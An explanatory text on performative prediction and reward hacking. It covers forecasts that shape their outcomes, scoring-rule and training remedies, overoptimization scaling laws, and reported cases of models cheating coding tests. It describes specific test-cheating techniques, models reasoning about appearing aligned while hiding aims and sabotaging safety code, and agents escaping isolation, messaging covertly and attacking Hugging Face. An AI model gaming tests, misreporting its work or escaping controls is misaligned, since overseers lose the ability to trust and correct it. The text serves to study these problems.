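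The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70 per cent, the highest at which care is still withheld. Its expected squared error is (0.7 − 0.9)² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.13, compared with about (0.7 − 0.2)² + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.41 for a forecast just above 70 per cent. Maximising the score therefore also maximises deaths.

### Why a better scoring rule is not enough

In the bank example the best forecast was at least accurate. That was a consequence of the simple assumption that depositors react only at one threshold. If they react gradually, let f′(p) be the slope of f, the change in the true risk for each unit of change in the forecast. Setting the derivative of the expected reward to zero shows that any best forecast strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

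p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½)

The left side is the error in the forecast. It is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or is 50 per cent. Near a fixed point, a small misreport barely reduces accuracy, since the square of a small error is tiny, but it also shifts the true risk, and the remaining uncertainty changes in direct proportion to that shift.

Suppose the only fixed point is 30 per cent, and each ten-point rise in the forecast raises the true risk by two points. The best-scoring report is then about 23 per cent, which makes the true risk about 29 per cent. Reporting this instead of 30 per cent improves the expected score by less than 0.003 per forecast, so a trainer would need very many questions to detect the difference. If each ten-point rise in the forecast raises the true risk by more than five points, the best-scoring report in this example is zero.

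Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that changing the scoring rule can't remove the problem in general. For every strictly proper scoring rule, and every fixed point at which no outcome has probability 0 or 1, some reaction f has that point as its only fixed point and yet gives a higher expected score to another forecast. This is true even among reactions that dampen the forecast's influence. They also showed that if f is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth and varied family, the best forecast almost surely isn't a fixed point, unless it lies at the edge of the scale.

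They also measured the error in simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated linear reactions. Under a score equivalent to the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast was an average straight-line distance of 0.100 from the true distribution it produced and 0.152 from the fixed point. The reactions were artificial, so these figures don't estimate how large the error is for any real forecaster.

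For yes-or-no events, a designer who knows a limit on the slope of f can choose a scoring rule that keeps the error as small as desired, but the rule must punish mistakes far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even an accurate forecaster would favour some fixed points over others, as in the bank example. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but its model covers only yes-or-no events, makes particular assumptions about how forecasts affect them, and includes audits.

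### Holding the outcome fixed during training

The update rule determines whether training moves a model towards the optimal forecast or a stable one. Supervised learning treats the outcome as constant, so it ignores how the forecast p affects the outcome's probability, f(p). Under the Brier reward, the expected update to the forecast is therefore proportional to f(p) − p, which is zero only at a fixed point.

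Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, call this placing a stop-gradient in front of the outcome. A stop-gradient is an instruction in training software to use a value as normal but send no correction back through it. They proved that repeated updates of this kind converge to a nearby fixed point if the steps are small enough and the slope of f at that point is less than 1. Another version, which they take from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, trains on the average of all past losses. If f and the scoring rule are smooth, this version can converge only to fixed points.

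A model trained this way on the bank would drift to a forecast of 10 per cent if it started at 30 per cent, and to 98 per cent if it started at 70. Treutlein and Hudson prefer such models because the training does not push the forecast towards failure just because failure is predictable, but an unlucky starting point still ruins the bank.

In the intensive care unit, the forecast has no fixed point to converge to. Below the threshold, deaths push it up, and above the threshold, recoveries push it down. With small steps, the forecast hovers around 70 per cent and is at or below the threshold about five-sevenths of the time. Overall, 70 per cent of these patients die, so the forecast looks perfectly calibrated, but extra care for all of them would have reduced the death rate to 20 per cent.

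The policy gradient has no such stop-gradient, so it also rewards an answer for its effect on the event. If a model samples 10 and 98 per cent forecasts of the bank's failure equally often, the 98 per cent forecasts receive a higher reward on average and training reinforces them. Turtel and colleagues trained their forecaster this way but avoided the problem because their Polymarket questions had already resolved. In *FutureWorld*, the events have not yet happened, so avoiding the problem depends on nobody acting on the forecasts.

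Training on past events doesn't determine how a model will behave once people use it. Hudson lists ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence even though nobody trained it to. It might learn on historical data to search internally for the forecast with the highest expected score, and carry that habit over to questions where the search can find manipulative answers. Developers might also select among models by some process other than gradient descent.

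### Selecting the models that score best

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested the effect of such selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own future data. They call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist.

The tasks are deliberately simple, so that a learner that responded to the incentive would be easy to spot. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero, so the accurate forecast for each is zero. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number becomes exactly zero on the next step. The learner can make its later task easier by accepting a worse score now.

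Ordinary gradient descent passed this test almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop around gradient descent. It trains many learners in parallel, and after a set number of steps it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and varies the copies' learning rates. With large populations, the learners often began to give the inaccurate forecast that made the next step easier, even though the loss function hadn't changed.

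A second task was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating subtracts half a point now and adds a full point on the next step. The learner's training rule gave no weight to future rewards, so it should have defected every time. It did with ordinary training, but population-based training again produced cooperation, more often with larger populations and more frequent selection.

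Cooperation appeared even when selection took place after every step and so couldn't have favoured long-term rewards directly. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection relied on a correlation instead, in which a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, which makes its present reward higher.

Experiments with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, supported this explanation without any second loop. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner came to cooperate most of the time, but this required a particular starting state and an artificial first memory. From an ordinary start, it always defected. Setting a learner to ignore the future therefore does not quite guarantee that it will.

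The third environment imitated a news recommender. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. With population-based training, the recommender predicted clicks more accurately, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users shifted sooner. Among recommenders below about 60 per cent accuracy, population-based training was associated with smaller shifts. The experiment shows that a procedure for improving accuracy can increase a change that the environment permits. It can't show that real recommenders change their users, because the researchers built these reactions into the environment.

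The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes the next step easier, another learner gets the benefit. This reduced the behaviour in the simple tasks to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20 per cent with ten learners and selection at every step. It had no clear effect in the news environment, where the copies diverged and a forecast that suited one no longer suited another. The method also needs several similar environments, so a trainer could rotate flood models among towns but could not do the same with models that forecast one country's inflation.

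### Asking what would happen if nobody read the forecast

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if people didn't see its prediction. To train one, a trainer can seal a random share of its forecasts until the outcome is known and compute rewards from those alone. A sealed forecast can't alter the event, so the original proof of honesty applies again. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, most earlier work on AI systems that only make predictions tried to remove the predictions' influence on outcomes with methods like counterfactual oracles.

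In the intensive care unit, patients with sealed forecasts would get no extra care, and the model would learn to report a 90 per cent risk of death. When staff read that forecast, they would give the extra care, and 20 per cent of the patients would die. The forecast would be far from the actual death rate but still useful, provided the staff understood that it gave the risk if they did not act on it.

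The method assumes that sealing a forecast stops it from affecting the outcome. In a follow-up, Maxwell proposed asking for forecasts on the condition that everyone ignores the predictor, and added that the condition might have to cover other powerful predictors too. Otherwise, people's reactions to a rival predictor's forecast can still affect the outcome, and that forecast may be nearly the same as the sealed one.

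If the hospital seals one forecast in a hundred and scores only those, training requires a hundred times as many patients to get the same number of scored outcomes. The patients whose forecasts are sealed also go without a treatment that would have saved most of them. A developer who later picks the model with the best accuracy on all forecasts, sealed or not, restores the incentive that sealing removed.

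Unless such a forecast is sealed, nobody may ever be able to score it. In the summer of 2014, one projection put the number of Ebola cases at up to 1.4 million by early 2015 if growth continued without further intervention. People used it to call for action, and it may have helped bring about the international response that kept the actual number far lower. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* lists it as a forecast that may have prevented what it predicted. The low count doesn't show that the projection was wrong, because the projection assumed no further intervention.

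### Forecasting each possible action

A predictor can instead give one forecast for each action that people might take. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with a simplified epidemic, in which many people will be infected unless officials impose distancing. If officials do so only when the forecast probability of many infections is above 50 per cent, no single forecast can be correct, because a high forecast leads to distancing, which prevents the infections, and a low one leaves them to happen. A predictor can still be correct whatever officials do if it gives two forecasts, 100 per cent without distancing and 0 per cent with it.

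This works only if the condition captures the forecast's whole influence on the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if a designer knows only which variables affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed exactly when the condition does this. In Hudson's example of a condition that is too coarse, a diner asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant but doesn't specify the meal, so the predictor can still influence the outcome by discouraging the diner from ordering one of the dishes.

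Even when a correct answer exists, the score may not reward it. An honest predictor in the intensive care unit, asked about both options, would forecast 90 per cent mortality without extra care and 20 per cent with it. The hospital would provide the care, and the predictor's expected loss would be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the predictor instead reported 90 per cent without care and 95 per cent with it, the hospital would withhold the care and the expected loss would be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Because the hospital wouldn't provide the care, no outcome would show that the 95 per cent forecast was false.

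Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this difficulty is general. With a single predictor, and a score that treats all outcomes alike, a decision maker can't both reward honest forecasts and always take the option that looks best. Later researchers avoided the result by dropping one of its conditions. One option is to take every action with some known probability, so that any forecast might be tested, but a hospital would then have to withhold care from some patients at random. Another is to reward the predictor more for better outcomes, which aligns its incentives with the decision maker's, but then somebody has to specify what counts as a better outcome, a problem that scoring purely on accuracy was meant to avoid.

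Boeken and colleagues also propose scoring a forecast p by an estimate of the gap between p and f(p), the probability it produced. For a yes-or-no event with the Brier score, this means penalising (p − f(p))² and leaving out f(p)(1 − f(p)), the term that rewards predictable outcomes. A single outcome isn't enough to separate the two terms, but with two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂ under the same forecast, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) averages to (p − f(p))².

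Under this score, the forecasts of 10 and 98 per cent for the bank would both have an expected loss of zero, so the forecaster would gain nothing by predicting failure. The method needs at least two comparable cases that react independently to the same forecast. A hospital may have such cases, but a country holding an election does not. The method also doesn't help where no accurate forecast exists. If the intensive care unit still asked for one number, the loss would be 0.04 at 70 per cent and about 0.25 just above it, so the score would still favour withholding care.

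### Making predictors compete

Hudson keeps the conditional forecasts and adds a second predictor. Each predictor's reward is its own proper score minus the other's, so the rewards always add up to zero. A predictor no longer gains by steering the decision towards a more predictable outcome, because doing so raises the other's score by as much as its own. It can get ahead only by forecasting the outcome of the chosen action more accurately than the other does.

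The decision rule matters too. In one version, the decision maker considers only the most favourable forecast for each action. If one predictor in the intensive care unit forecasts 95 per cent mortality with extra care and the other honestly reports 20, the hospital provides the care. The dishonest predictor loses by (0.95 − 0.2)², or about 0.56, and the honest one gains the same amount. If both predictors exaggerate, either can gain by reporting honestly.

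Hudson proves that with two or more predictors, the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, a situation in which no predictor could gain by changing its own forecasts. Among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scores of this form can guarantee this. The guarantee of honesty about actions not taken is weaker, ensuring only that predictors gain nothing from small lies about them.

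In the experiments, a randomly generated neural network set the probabilities of eight outcomes for each of eight actions. Hudson trained predictors with the gradient passing through their effect on the decision, so that training would reward manipulation wherever it improved their score. Without competition, the models became most accurate about whichever action the simulated decision maker chose, because they steered the choice towards predictable actions. Their accuracy over all actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy over all actions and the decision maker's results both kept rising.

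In another experiment, Hudson tested two ways to remove manipulation from models that had already learned it. One method blocked the gradient that flows through the decision. The other made each model compete against a slightly different version of itself, produced by randomly switching off parts of the network. Competition removed the manipulation faster and more completely.

The theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, and the experiments relaxed this assumption only slightly. Two models trained on the same data are more likely to share mistakes. When both make the same mistake, neither gains nor loses by it, and the score doesn't reveal it.

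The argument also requires that predictors affect the outcome only through the decision. If a predictor can change events in another way, zero-sum scoring rewards it for causing outcomes that its rivals rated unlikely. Traders in prediction markets already have this incentive. Before Michigan's 2018 Senate election, an unknown pollster released a survey, apparently fake, that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of the sitting senator, Debbie Stabenow. The price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as little as 63 before closing the day at 70. The person who claimed to have started the pollster was in a chat room with people who bet on such markets. The pollster denied trying to move the price, and a political scientist who studied the case thought the main motive was probably mischief.

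## How a trained model learns to game its score

A forecaster can also earn more reward without improving its forecasts or influencing events if the outcomes used to score it are recorded wrongly. Suppose the town's river gauge tends to jam when snowmelt carries branches downstream. On such mornings the true chance of a flood is 60 per cent, but the gauge misses three floods out of four, so it records a flood only 15 per cent of the time. A model that reports 60 per cent gets an average reward of −0.33, and one that reports 15 per cent gets −0.13. If they were scored against what the river actually did, the first would average −0.24 and the second −0.44. The Brier score is still strictly proper, but it rewards an honest forecast of the gauge reading rather than of the flood.

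The general problem is called Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. In reinforcement learning, researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns high reward through a flaw in the reward without doing what its designers wanted.

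### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares a true reward, which captures what the designers want, with a proxy reward, which the training uses. Let J₁(π) be the expected total of the true reward under a policy π, and J₂(π) the expected total of the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

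J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, the proxy ranks π above π′, while the true reward ranks π′ above π. The two flood models are such a pair. The definition is met if a wrong ranking exists, even if training never finds it.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can only clean a room or leave it alone. But it becomes hackable if the robot can also clean a room on randomly chosen days. The proxy then gives half a point for cleaning only the attic on half the days and nothing for cleaning only the kitchen every day, though the owner would prefer the clean kitchen.

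Skalse and colleagues proved that, in every environment of the kind they studied, a proxy reward can be hacked unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards ranks all policies equal. A policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as weights. Each reward function therefore has a direction in which changing these frequencies raises the total fastest. If the proxy's direction differs from the true reward's and the policy can change slightly in any direction, some small change raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that do well on the proxy.

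If the designer allows only a finite list of policies, other unhackable proxies usually exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the original theorem on this lacked a condition. If the action frequencies of all the policies lie on one straight line, every reward that distinguishes between them ranks them in one of two opposite orders, so two such rewards either agree completely or are hackable. The paper also proves a version of the main result for world models. When a planner can choose from a rich enough set of policies, an imperfect world model will rank some pair of policies wrongly unless it preserves the whole ranking or ranks all policies equally.

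Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict". It counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if the only wrongly ranked policies are ones that training would hardly ever reach, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) instead define reward hacking as what occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. If the base policy were an untrained forecaster, a trained version that learned a few tricks but still forecast better would not count as reward hacking.

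### How training finds a flaw

Training can lead a model to exploit a flaw in its reward even if the model doesn't represent the reward or plan to exploit it. Suppose a language model is learning to write programs and gets a reward of 1 if its program passes a set of automatic tests. On one kind of problem, it writes a correct program 20 per cent of the time. In one answer in a thousand, the program happens to exit before the tests have run, and the testing software records a pass because it found no failures.

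The policy gradient makes this answer more likely, just as it does a correct one. In the simplest policy, which has a separate adjustable weight for each kind of answer, the average push towards exiting early equals its probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average reward. At the start this is 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008. Once the model exits early in 10 per cent of its answers, the average reward is 0.28 and the push is 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.072, or 90 times as strong. The behaviour therefore spreads slowly at first and then quickly, while a developer who watches only the reward sees steady progress.

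With further training, ways of exiting early that work on almost any test become more common, because they earn more reward than those that work on only one kind. Correct programs meanwhile make up a smaller share of the answers, so training reinforces them less often.

A model is especially likely to learn cheating from problems that nobody can solve honestly. Because GRPO scores each answer relative to its group, the model doesn't change if all eight answers in a group fail. If seven fail and one cheats successfully, the cheat is the only answer that training reinforces. The standard version divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives this lone success a weight of 2.6, compared with 1 for each success when half the group succeeds.

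The resulting change in behaviour can be abrupt. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments by Borja Ibarz and colleagues (2018) and Alexander Pan and colleagues (2022), in which the true reward and the proxy rose together at first, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Pan's group built imperfect rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

### Where the score can go wrong

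A learned reward model can mispredict what people want because it is trained on a limited number of human judgements and has to extend them to new cases. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp. More recently, models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. According to The Deep Feed's *OpenAI traces goblin quirk in GPT-5 models to personality training feedback loop* (2026), the company traced the habit to a reward that was meant to reinforce a "Nerdy" personality and gave higher scores to answers with creature metaphors. The habit then spread through other training data.

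A test or grader that involves no learning can also accept the wrong thing. One boat-racing game gave points for collecting objects along the course, and the trained boat circled, collecting them without finishing the race. Chandak and colleagues had to filter out the forecasting questions that contained their own answers, which had a similar flaw. The grader marked the answers correctly, but a model could get them right without forecasting anything.

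A system with enough access can instead interfere with the scoring, for example by altering a sensor or the file that stores its reward. Researchers call this reward tampering. The flood model can't do it because its only output is a number, but an agent with access to the town's computers might be able to edit the gauge readings.

Leike and colleagues distinguished tampering with the process that produces a reward from exploiting a reward while leaving that process intact. Skalse and colleagues consider the boundary imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering, and they treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. The difference still matters to developers, because improving a test achieves little if the system being tested can overwrite the result.

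### More optimisation, worse answers

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a language model can be optimised against an imperfect reward model before its answers get worse. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used scores from a reward model with 6 billion weights instead, and called these scores the gold reward. They trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

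With both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected, without any change to the model's weights.

To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they found that these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

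Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the improvement. Both come from fitting the formulas to data. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right at the very start, where its slope would be infinite.

With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of 147 answers gives a KL divergence of 4, so d = 2 and the gain is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, the highest possible. Choosing the best of about 22,000 gives d = 3 and a gain of 3 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.75. The proxy would give the answer chosen from 22,000 a higher score, but that answer would usually be worse. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after looking at values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

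Random errors in the proxy explain only part of the curve. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Then answers that score two points above average on the proxy are, on average, one point above average in gold reward. Half of the apparent improvement is noise, but the average gold reward still rises with the proxy score and never falls.

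Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They had seen optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the trainer could optimise further before quality fell. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalising KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping training early, though the team warned that this result might depend on their settings.

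The gold reward was a model's output, so the experiment couldn't capture errors in human judgement. Gao and colleagues also thought their language models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and warned that stronger models might not follow the same curve.

Later work confirmed the shape of the curve more clearly than the exact formula. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. With quality judged by GPT-4, the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well.

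The same pattern appears when a model is trained to write programs that pass tests. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports coding experiments in which the pass rate on the flawed tests used for training rose to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12.

Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the results depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their model, with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the largest possible improvement in true reward grows roughly as

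√min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds about log M, the comparisons contain too little information to support further improvement. More data raises the limit on improvement very slowly. If the limit were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, trained on preferences without noise, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold reward achieved, while √M explained 80.3 per cent, so the data clearly favoured slow growth. But log M explained 99.0 per cent, too close to √log M to tell the two apart. The larger proxies gave better evidence for √log M. The tests used best-of-n sampling and a method that reweights existing answers, so they do not show that the rule holds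 for reinforcement learning.

Aouad and colleagues' theory also suggests that over-optimisation is avoidable in principle. To show that the limit can be approached, they construct an ideal proxy that scores each answer by its expected true reward given all the comparisons. Any policy's expected proxy score then equals its expected true reward, so maximising one can't lower the other. The fall that Gao and colleagues observed can occur only when the proxy is worse than this ideal, as trained reward models are.

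### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

Learning to cheat on one task can change how a model behaves on others. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied this using coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its real models, choosing ones whose tests a model could cheat. To make sure the model discovered the cheats, they described them in its prompt or trained it further on synthetic documents about them.

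One cheat ended the program with a success signal before the tests could fail. Another returned an object that counted as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeded. A third added a file that changed how the testing software reported its results.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers had expected. They also tested it on unrelated tasks, such as answering questions about its goals, responding to requests from malicious actors and working as a coding assistant. The training had not rewarded misbehaviour on any of these tasks, but misbehaviour increased sharply at about the point where the model learned to cheat. When the researchers asked about its goals, around half of its responses included reasoning about appearing aligned while hiding other aims. When they asked it to work on code for a research project on detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage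 the work in 12 per cent of attempts.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model standard safety training based on chat conversations. It behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the training had worked.

When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but the broader misbehaviour largely disappeared. This suggests that the broader misbehaviour depends on the model having learned to associate cheating with other misconduct, and not just on the reward for cheating.

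The experiment can't show how often this happens in ordinary training. The researchers had selected vulnerable environments and taught the model the cheats in advance, and some of their tests of misbehaviour were contrived. But the effect does not seem unique to their set-up. Beigi and colleagues cite two other studies, including one of their own, in which models trained on exploitable coding tasks later misbehaved elsewhere.

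### When a model cheats on the test of its ability

Cheating also makes it hard to tell how capable a trained model is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon. The 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used more than 100 coding tasks, the longest of which would take a person a whole day.

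In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts:

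| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts where the model cheated removed all the data for several long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

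METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of its best competitors. It also noted that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the detected rate for GPT-5.6 Sol could change with different wording.

A developer who compares versions of a model during training faces the same difficulty. If a new version scores higher because it cheats more, the developer may mistake it for a more capable model and keep it. Selecting versions by score can therefore favor cheating, just as the policy gradient does when it reinforces individual answers that score well by cheating.

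### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, cheating during an evaluation led to an attack on another company. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol.

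Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because the specified weakness in the target software couldn't be exploited, which the designers of ExploitGym had not intended.

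Accounts differ on what the agents were looking for. Small's *OpenAI shocked the world when its AI agents hacked another company* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the agents were trying to cheat by searching for answers online. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the scorer worked rather than stealing an answer key.

METR's account fits the sequence of events better. The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as answers. In their reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained a code and reject any that came from a shortcut. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented such a check, so the codes would have been enough. The two explanations may partly describe different stages, since OpenAI's covers the escape to the internet as well as the attack. METR also cautions that its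 investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

The agents reasoned from a false theory of how the scoring worked, which led them to look for ways around a check that didn't exist. This goes beyond repeating a trick that had earned reward before. It shows that a trained model can come to reason about its score, though reward doesn't automatically produce such reasoning. It doesn't show whether the model pursued a high score for its own sake or only as part of completing its task.

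The July tasks evaluated existing models, so any role reward played must have come during their earlier training. NASCUS's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a precedent from May, when agents in training used OpenAI's infrastructure to communicate and get help with difficult tasks. Some of those tasks were impossible without hacking or other misbehaviour. OpenAI shut down the message board the agents had used. Its investigators reportedly found that the models became more likely to probe their surroundings for weaknesses during training.

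Before the full reports came out, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) drew attention to the training run, suspecting that the use of a reward signal during the May incident was key to understanding what had gone wrong. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls reward hacking a common problem in training and evaluations and lists it among the lessons for alignment. It adds that persistence, though valuable, can amplify misalignment.

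This history is consistent with training having rewarded cheating and so made it more common, but it is not a controlled experiment. The models' skill at hacking, their persistence, the reduced safeguards and the impossible tasks may all have contributed to the cheating. METR's investigation did not cover the training incidents, so its evidence from July can't separate these causes. To measure the effect of the reward, OpenAI would have to train two copies of the same model, withhold reward from one whenever it cheated, and give both the same impossible tasks.

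## Why equal scores can hide different internals

The Hugging Face agents' actions were consistent with more than one motive. Even a complete record of scores can leave this kind of ambiguity, because models that work differently inside can give the same answers throughout training. For example, the flood model that relied on wet soil and the one that relied on the date had identical records for ten years.

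In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data. Held-out data comes from the same source as the training data, but the trainer sets it aside for testing.

### When a reward cannot separate two models

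Two reward functions, R and R′, may give the same score to every answer a model produces during training. Training uses only those scores from the reward function, so replacing R with R′ would change none of the updates. If the random choices in training are also the same, a run with R and a run with R′ end with identical weights. The trained model is then as much a product of R′ as of R, even if the designer wrote R and would be appalled by R′.

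If two models with different mechanisms give the same answers, with the same probabilities, in every training situation, then every external reward gives them the same expected score. This holds for any reward formula, because the formula depends only on the answers. To distinguish the models, a trainer has to add a situation in which their answers differ, or use something other than their answers.

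Training still returns one model, and which one depends on factors such as the starting weights, the network's design and the size of each update. Researchers call the resulting preference for some solutions over others an inductive bias.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple epidemic model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, but about 30 per cent of the population is ill at the peak in the first case and about 4.5 per cent in the second. D'Amour and colleagues show two fitted models that match the early data identically but predict peaks orders of magnitude apart. The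 fitted values depended on the starting guess for D.

When a training procedure is underspecified, models trained in the same way can fail differently. A flaw in the data that makes the wrong method score best is a different problem. In one set of skin photographs, for example, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged cancerous, so a model needed to use the ink to get the best score. Models trained on those photographs would tend to share the fault of relying on the ink.

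D'Amour and colleagues used real medical data to build 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together in groups, so each predictor used a different representative of each group. All 1,000 did about equally well on British patients, but their accuracy on non-British patients varied far more. The rank correlation between the two results was only 0.135, so knowing which predictor was best for British patients did little to help choose one for non-British patients.

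For neural networks, the team retrained the same model several times, often changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices in a training run. Fifty image classifiers trained this way had almost the same accuracy, 75.9 per cent, give or take 0.11. The team then ran stress tests on such groups of models, using inputs designed to reveal how a model generalises. They found evidence of underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

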